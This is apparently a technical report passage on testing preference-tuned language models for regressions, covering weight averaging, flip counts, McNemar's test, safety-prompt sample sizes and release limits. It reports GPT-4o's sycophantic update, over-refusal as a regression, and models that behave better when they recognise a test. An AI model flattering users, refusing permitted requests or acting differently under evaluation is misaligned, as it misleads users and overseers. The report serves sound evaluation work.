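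Hugging Face tuned SmolLM3 on preferences with Anchored Preference Optimization, the family of losses that includes APO-Zero. Scores improved on most tests but fell on RULER, which measures how well a model uses long texts. Hugging Face averaged several preference-tuned checkpoints, then combined the result with an earlier checkpoint that handled long texts well, using weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The released model recovered the base model's RULER score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Hugging Face traced the drop mainly to an earlier stage of training on reasoning, so this case shows that averaging can restore an ability but doesn't show that preference tuning caused the drop.

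When a tuned model is averaged with earlier versions, giving the earlier versions a larger share removes more of the tuning. In *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), the developers first used SFT to teach models Wolof, a West African language. They then ran DPO on 233,804 pairs, none of them in Wolof, covering instructions, knowledge, code, mathematics and safety. The best average gave equal weight to the original, SFT and DPO models, so it kept two thirds of the change from SFT and one third of the change from DPO. If DPO taught a model to refuse harmful requests, an average like this could undo part of that training, so the averaged model's refusals need retesting.

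*Model Merging* (2026), a review of the field, notes that developers often use averaging to recover lost skills, but that researchers have studied this use less systematically. An average of two good models can also be worse than either. *Command A* (2025), on the training of Cohere's model of that name, reports that a few SFT steps at a low learning rate repaired much of the loss after merging. Many scores then matched or exceeded those of the specialised models used in the merge.

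Developers can also train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and add both sets of changes to the original weights. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), combining two DPO models this way lowered the helpfulness score from 0.668 to 0.641 and the harmlessness score from 0.645 to 0.619. Combining two SFT models lowered each score by about four times as much. The experiment used GPT-2 Medium, which has only 355 million parameters, so a team with a larger model would have to repeat it before relying on the result.

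## Testing the tuned model for regressions

The remedies protect only the abilities that somebody measures, so a team has to compare the tuned model with the model before tuning, question by question, on everything the model must still do. Warning signs during training can help the team decide where to look.

### Averages and win rates

A model's average score can stay level while its scores on individual tests change a lot. The table shows Qu and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B before and after tuning with SLiC-HF, a version of the SLiC method described earlier. TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and WinoGrande measures common sense.

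| Test | SFT only | SLiC-HF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.5 | 62.7 | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 60.2 | 57.9 | −2.4 |
| HellaSwag | 81.3 | 80.6 | −0.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.5 | 50.8 | +5.3 |
| WinoGrande | 74.4 | 74.4 | −0.1 |
| GSM8K | 49.2 | 46.5 | −2.7 |
| **Average** | **62.2** | **62.1** | **−0.1** |

The gain on TruthfulQA almost exactly offsets the losses in science and mathematics, so anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that tuning had changed nothing.

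A win rate also doesn't show how many of the other answers got worse. In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tuned Mistral 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the tuned model had a win rate of 50.0%, but 32.2% of its answers were worse than the ones it gave before tuning. In one example, a user asked what the toughest questions in the world are. The model listed some before tuning but avoided a direct answer afterwards.

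A real overall gain can also hide a loss in one subject. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. The newer model scored 1.6 points higher overall, but in physics its performance worsened on about three questions for every two on which it improved. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but did worse in law. These were full version updates, with far more training than a typical DPO run, so the results don't show how much DPO changes a model.

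### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had trained the update using reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is a well-documented case of a developer relying on the wrong measurements when deciding to release a model, though it isn't evidence about DPO's effects because the update didn't use DPO.

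According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including the new feedback signal, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Automated tests of the combined model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model based on the positive results.

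The rollout finished on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. The next day it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which had also helped to train the model. If users reward flattery in the moment, a more flattering model does better in both training and the test. A team that trains with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down logs runs the same risk if it then evaluates the model with the same kind of ratings.

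OpenAI has since said that behavioural problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability can block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and, for some releases, run an early trial with volunteers. Letting testers' impressions block a release could make decisions arbitrary, since somebody will usually dislike something, so a sensible compromise is to turn each concern into a test. If three testers find the model too agreeable, a colleague can write a hundred prompts that invite agreement and run both models on them the same day.

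### What to test

The suite below tests for the regressions described in this report. The named tests are examples that a team can replace with harder or newer ones.

| Part | Possible tests | Loss it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH | Errors in calculation and in chains of steps |
| Code | HumanEval, MBPP | Programs that look right but fail when run |
| Multi-step reasoning | BBH | Losing track of conditions or objects |
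| Knowledge | MMLU, MMLU-Pro, reported by subject | Forgotten facts, often in a few subjects only |
| Long inputs | RULER | Missing information far back in a long text |
| Output format | IFEval, the product's own schemas | Answers that other software can't read; responses that never end |
| Harmful requests, one turn | SORRY-Bench, HarmBench, plain and disguised | Fewer refusals, or refusals that fail when the wording changes |
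| Harmful requests, several turns | Scripted conversations that escalate | Giving in after persistence or a harmless opening |
| Harmless look-alikes | XSTest, WildJailbreak's harmless half | Over-refusal |
| Sycophancy | Questions with and without a user's wrong opinion | Agreeing instead of answering correctly |
| The product's own tasks | Real requests, with private details removed | Losses that no public test covers |

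The multi-turn part needs separate prompts because a model can refuse a request sent alone but comply with it at the end of a friendly conversation. For reasoning models, graders should also read the reasoning, because it can contain harmful details even when the final answer is a refusal (Sun, Liu and colleagues, *SAVeR²*, 2026).

Part of the sycophancy test can work without a judge. The team asks a factual question neutrally, then asks it again with a line such as "I'm fairly sure it's 1912", where 1912 is wrong. If the model answers 90% of the neutral questions correctly but only 70% of those with a wrong suggestion, the 20-point gap measures how far it defers to the user. The team compares that gap before and after tuning. This doesn't cover the worst GPT-4o behaviour, which involved emotions and decisions. Testing for that requires prompts in which, for example, a user announces that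 they will leave their job tonight after one bad meeting, and a grader with written criteria for what counts as encouragement.

Each part of the evaluation needs its own result. Sun and colleagues count any gain in reasoning as zero when they calculate the safety tax. Applying that rule to each test separately stops a gain in code from cancelling a loss in mathematics.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

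A test that the model has nearly mastered is poor at finding moderate damage, because a weakened model can still pass it. Suppose tuning lowers the chance of getting each reasoning step right from 99.9% to 99%. The score then falls from 99.7% to 97.0% on three-step problems, and from 98% to 82% on 20-step problems. A team that ran only the three-step problems might dismiss the drop as noise. Easy tests do reveal a collapse, such as broken output, so a hundred easy questions are still a useful quick check early on.

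Very hard tests fail for the opposite reason, since a model that scores near zero before tuning can't score much lower afterward. Sometimes the low score comes from a scoring fault rather than the test's difficulty. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) had to drop a mathematics test for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model because the scoring program couldn't read its answers and the starting score was close to zero.

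For 52% of the questions in Cacioli's Llama comparison, both versions were always right or always wrong over ten tries each. The most informative questions are those the starting model solves some of the time. These differ from model to model, so GSM8K suits a model that solves 60% of it but not one that solves 97%. A list of borderline questions from another model won't help much. Cacioli found almost no correlation (0.11) between the questions whose results changed in the Llama update and those whose results changed in the Qwen update.

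### Keeping the comparison fair

Any difference in test conditions between the two models can look like an effect of tuning. The team should use the same prompts, worked examples in the prompts, sampling temperature, length limit, program for extracting answers, serving software and hardware for both.

Even then, results vary. Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same command on about 25,000 questions, with the model always choosing the most probable token. In theory the two runs should have been identical, but the answers to 1.3% of the questions changed between right and wrong. Rounding errors add up differently from run to run and occasionally change which token is most probable. Changing the serving software or hardware raised the figure to as much as 2.8%. The overall scores barely moved, because the changes went in both directions. On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions,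 these rates would mean between 17 and 36 changed results with no change to the model.

A software fault can distort a score much more. The 70-billion-parameter model's score appeared to fall from 57% to 18% in one compressed version. When Kübler and colleagues ran some of the questions in different serving software, the drop was much smaller, and they concluded that the first program probably had a bug.

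The length limit needs care because preference tuning often makes answers longer. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) left out responses that hit the limit, because a cut-off answer is weak evidence of ability. That suits its research question, but a team making a release decision should count these responses separately, since a product with the same limit will cut them off too.

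The AI judge must also stay the same, because a different judge can reverse the result. Zhu and colleagues graded one DPO model's summaries with three judges. Its win rate was 57.4% with a reward model, 51.5% with Llama 3 70B and 27.2% with GPT-4 Turbo. Companies also retire judge models, including Arena-Hard's original judge. A team that saved the starting model's responses can have a new judge grade both models' responses, but a team that saved only the scores has to generate the starting model's responses again.

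### The procedure

1. **Write down the suite and the release limits before training.** A team that sets limits after seeing the results will be tempted to set them where the model passes.
2. **Test the starting model twice.** The differences between the two runs show how many results change by chance. If the starting model has been through SFT, test the model from before SFT as well.
3. **Test every saved checkpoint item by item.** For each question, save the response, the extracted answer and the grade. A small version of the suite is enough for most checkpoints, with the full suite for the two or three best.
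4. **Sample several responses per question.** Three to five are usually affordable, at the temperature the product will use.
5. **Read the flips.** A flip is a question whose result changed, in either direction.
6. **Run the chosen checkpoint on questions held back until now.** If a team picks the best of ten checkpoints by their scores, the winner's score is partly luck. Fresh questions remove that advantage.
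7. **Compare the results with the limits.** The model to test is the exact one that will be released, after any weight averaging or compression and with its final system prompt.

Reading the flips shows why the scores changed. In one GSM8K problem, Judy teaches 5 dance classes every weekday and 8 on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. Sheng and Lu report that Qwen 2.5 correctly gave her weekly income as $7,425, while the newer Qwen 3 gave $2,925. The wrong figure is the income from 13 classes, so the model probably added 5 and 8 without first multiplying the 5 by the number of weekdays, which looks like a real reasoning error. Other flips are correct answers in a new format, responses cut off at the length limit, unnecessary refusals or grader mistakes, and each needs a different fix.

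Reviewers should read flips in both directions without knowing which model wrote which response. If they look only for reasons to discount the tuned model's failures, they will find some and still count its lucky successes.

### Counting flips

Suppose a model answers 23 fewer of GSM8K's 1,319 questions correctly after tuning. That is a drop of 1.7 points, about the same as Qwen3-32B's drop after DPO. We can't tell from the score alone whether the drop is due to chance. If the model went from about 60% to 58% and we treated the two scores as independent, the drop would be only 0.9 standard errors.

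But the two models answered the same questions, and McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, makes use of that. Let b be the number of questions that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right. If tuning has made no difference to accuracy, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The standard deviation of b − c is then the square root of the number of flips, so

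z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, drop out of the formula. The same loss of 23 questions can therefore be weak or strong evidence:

| | Many flips | Few flips |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong (b) | 83 | 43 |
| Wrong to right (c) | 60 | 20 |
| Net loss | 23 | 23 |
| z | 1.92 | 2.90 |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.054 | 0.004 |
| 95% interval for the drop, in points | −0.03 to 3.5 | 0.6 to 2.9 |

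The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if accuracy hadn't changed. In the first case, tuning changed many answers, and chance could barely explain the net loss. In the second, it changed fewer answers, but most of the changes were for the worse.

Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided version of the test, which tests only for losses and computes the coin-toss probability directly. It gives the first case a p-value of about 0.03 instead of 0.054. A one-sided test makes sense when the question is whether the model got worse, but the team has to choose it in advance so that they can't pick whichever version gives the answer they want.

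The number of flips alone doesn't measure damage. In Kübler and colleagues' tests of compressed models, one version of Llama 3.1 8B had flips on 8.7% of questions and lost no accuracy, while another had flips on 9.0% and lost 0.8 points (p ≈ 0.00002). Published flip rates also use different denominators. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on flips in image recognition, divides right-to-wrong flips by all test items, while Sheng and Lu divide by the items the old model got right. For a model that started with 791 correct answers, the 83 flips are 6.3% by the first method and 10.5% by the second.

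Many answers can change even when the average score changes little. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that more than 60% of answers flipped from right to wrong in some model updates, and that these flips were more common when the overall gain was small. Users who relied on the old answers notice each flip, regardless of the average.

The flip count also shows how small a loss a test can detect. The standard error of a change in accuracy is roughly √(share of questions that flip / number of questions). If 10% flip, the standard error is 0.9 points on GSM8K but 2.5 points on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. HumanEval alone could easily miss a true loss of 4 points in coding.

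### Guesses and repeated samples

On multiple-choice tests, some answers flip between right and wrong by luck. A model that scores 80% on four-option questions gets about 7 of those points from lucky guesses. If tuning changes only the guesses, three quarters of those lucky answers become wrong, so 5% of all questions go from right to wrong and another 5% go from wrong to right.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, subtract an estimate of such flips:

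chance flips = (1 − score before) / (options − 1) × (1 − score after)

Here that comes to only 1.3%. The correction is probably too small in many cases, because the formula assumes that the questions a model guessed before tuning are no harder for it afterwards than any others. But the model usually still doesn't know the answers to those questions. McNemar's test doesn't need the correction, because guesses change from right to wrong as often as from wrong to right. Guesses make the test less sensitive but don't create a false loss.

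Sampling each question several times reduces this noise. It can also reveal changes that a single response misses, such as a drop from solving a question nine times in ten to six. Cacioli compared ten samples per question with a single response at temperature 0. The single response missed 179 of the 425 questions that had changed according to the ten samples, and 83 of the 329 changes it flagged weren't reliable by the same measure.

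Those figures probably exaggerate the problem. Cacioli's threshold for Llama counted a difference of two correct answers in ten as a reliable change. For a question that both versions solve half the time, chance alone produces a difference at least that large about half the time. The threshold is too low for such questions because it is based on the average noise across the test, and the many questions that are always right or always wrong lower that average. Sampling several answers per question is still worthwhile, but even ten samples show only roughly whether performance on a single question has changed.

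When the model answers each question several times, each question has a solve rate instead of a right or wrong result, so McNemar's formula no longer applies directly. The team can subtract each question's solve rate before tuning from its rate after, then average the differences. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. If the model answers 1,319 questions five times each, that number is still 1,319, not 6,595. Groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage, need a further correction, which Cacioli credits to Miller (2024).

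### How many safety prompts

A model that passes a safety test with no failures may still give harmful answers at times. If it does so for 1% of harmful requests, it will get through 300 independent prompts without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99^300 = 0.049). When a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, or 1% for 300 prompts.

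| Prompts | Failures | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on the harm and on how often people try. If attempts are independent, someone who tries a request 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The limits in the table also apply only to requests like the ones tested. Testing 300 rewordings of ten requests provides an amount of evidence closer to that from ten different prompts than from 300.

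Comparing refusals before and after tuning takes fewer prompts than showing that failures are rare. If 20 of 300 prompts change from refusal to compliance and 5 change the other way, the refusal rate has dropped by 5 points and McNemar's z is 3.0. The same calculation on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones tests for a rise in over-refusal.

### Many tests at once

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, so a team that blocks a release whenever any p-value falls below 0.05 will block most harmless releases.

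The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a loss must have a p-value below 0.0025 to count as significant. This makes real losses easier to miss. The drop with 43 and 20 flips has a p-value of 0.004, so it would no longer be significant, although it is probably real.

For a release decision, it is usually better to treat a p-value below 0.05 as a reason to read the flips and repeat the test on new questions of the same kind. A false alarm has a 5% chance of recurring, so the chance of two in a row on a given test is 0.25%, the same as Bonferroni's threshold. A real loss will usually show up again if the second set is large enough.

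Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine the results of several tests. The pooled test counts all the flips as if they came from one large test. The max-drop test takes the test with the strongest evidence of a loss and uses simulation to estimate how often chance would produce a result that extreme in at least one test. Fisher's method combines the p-values of the separate tests. They suggest raising an alarm if any of the three resulting p-values falls below the threshold, which at the 5% level keeps the false alarm rate under 15%.

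Their work concerns compression, which can be expected to weaken all abilities. Preference tuning often improves some abilities and weakens others, so gains can cancel losses in the pooled test, as they can in an average. If mathematics has 83 losses and 60 gains, and knowledge has 60 losses and 83 gains, the pooled flips are 143 each way and z is zero. The max-drop test is therefore better suited to preference tuning.

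### Setting release limits

Whether a loss is statistically clear doesn't determine whether it is large enough to matter, so the limit should apply to the largest loss consistent with the data, which is the upper end of the interval for the drop. With a limit of 3 points in mathematics, the model with 43 and 20 flips passes because its loss, though almost certainly real, is at most about 2.9 points. The model with 83 and 60 flips fails because its loss may be anywhere from zero to 3.5 points. It isn't necessarily the worse model, but the team needs more questions or more samples to tell.

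A set of limits for a general assistant might look like this. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Part | Limit |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, code, reasoning, knowledge | Upper end of the interval for the drop below 3 points on each test |
| Long inputs | The same, at every length the product supports |
| Output format | At least 99.5% of responses readable by the product's software |
| Plain harmful requests | Harmful answers below 1% at the upper limit |
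| Disguised and multi-turn harmful requests | No measurable rise in harmful answers |
| The most dangerous requests | One confirmed failure stops the release |
| Harmless look-alikes | Refusals up by at most 2 points |
| Sycophancy | No wider gap between neutral and loaded questions |
| Product tasks | No confirmed failure on a short list of essential tasks |

The comparison should always include a fixed early version as well as the latest release. If each update is compared only with the previous release, a model that loses 1 point in each of five updates stays within a 3-point limit every time but ends up 5 points worse.

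Some losses are worth accepting. A team might accept a 2-point drop in mathematics in exchange for a large fall in harmful answers in a customer service product, but not in a tutoring product. Because of the limits, somebody has to make such decisions openly and record the reason for any exception.

### Cost

Testing at this level is manageable for a small or medium-sized model. Four responses to each GSM8K question make about 5,300 responses, or 1.6 million tokens at 300 tokens each. Ten tests of that size take 16 million tokens per model. Tests with long inputs, reasoning models or human graders cost much more, so it makes sense to save them for the final candidates.

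Teams can also drop questions that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on about 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions with a little randomness and found that its answers to 5,604 of them never changed. Removing such questions nearly halved the test and kept 86% to 89% of the flips in two compressed models. Dropping them is riskier after preference tuning, which can break behavior the old model always got right, such as refusing a certain request, so a random sample of them should stay in the suite.

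Predicting the flips doesn't work well enough to replace testing for them. On six updates of open models, Sheng and Lu tried signals such as the new model's confidence and the difference between the two models' probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence predicted flips well among questions that the old model had got right, but it was only a little better than chance if they didn't know which questions those were. For harder mathematics and code, comparing the two models' probabilities helped more often, but no signal worked best everywhere.

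They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they discuss had a clear net gain, 1.8 points (three problems) on HumanEval.

### Unreliable graders

Programs should grade whatever they can, including numerical answers, code and output formats. An AI judge can grade the rest, but people should check a random sample of its verdicts in each part of the suite, because its reliability can vary with the quality being judged. Janiak and colleagues' judge, for example, was reliable on safety but not on conciseness.

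Grader errors also change the safety limits. If a judge misses a fifth of harmful answers, finding no failures in 300 prompts puts the upper limit on the true failure rate at about 1.25% instead of 1%. If it wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail about 15 times in those 300 prompts. A person can correct the false flags by reading every flagged answer, but has to read a sample of the answers that passed to estimate how many harmful ones the judge missed.

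Clear criteria also help. When Sun and colleagues used an AI grader to score safety during training, they had a different model write guidelines for each prompt, including a list of the harmful details that a response might contain. The same approach could work in testing, because such a list leaves less to the grader's judgment.

### Contaminated tests

Public test questions often end up in training data, and a model may then memorise the answers. If the questions were in the pretraining data, the original and tuned models both score too high, but comparing their scores can still reveal a loss. The loss may look smaller than it is, because the tuned model can still recall an answer even if its reasoning is now too poor to work it out.

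Test questions in the preference data are a more serious problem. Only the tuned model has trained on them, so its score can rise while its ability falls. Before training, the team should search the preference prompts for test questions, including close rewordings. Another quick check is to change the names and numbers in a sample of mathematics problems. If the tuned model loses 1 point on the originals and 6 on the altered versions, the 6-point loss is the better guide to its change in ability. Private questions and recent requests from the product are safer still, provided nobody adds them to the next round of training data.

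### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better during the test. Many safety test prompts are easy to recognise because they are short, blunt and unlike what real users write. Preference tuning on similar prompts could teach a model to refuse only requests written in that style, which would raise its refusal rate on the test but change little in ordinary use.

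Testers can check whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test by writing each harmful request in two ways, once in the usual test style and once as a realistic message with context, a plausible purpose and a few typos. If the model refuses 98% of the first kind and 80% of the second, 80% is probably closer to the refusal rate users will see. The gap may instead arise because the added details make the requests seem less harmful, but the team has to address it either way. For reasoning models, searching the reasoning for remarks about being tested is also worthwhile, though finding none is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognize the test.

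A model that passes these tests may still behave differently after release. Releasing it first to a small share of users, while keeping the old model ready to restore, provides evidence that prepared tests can't. Reviewers should read a sample of those conversations (with users' permission) instead of relying on ratings alone, since the users in OpenAI's trial had seemed to like the sycophantic model.
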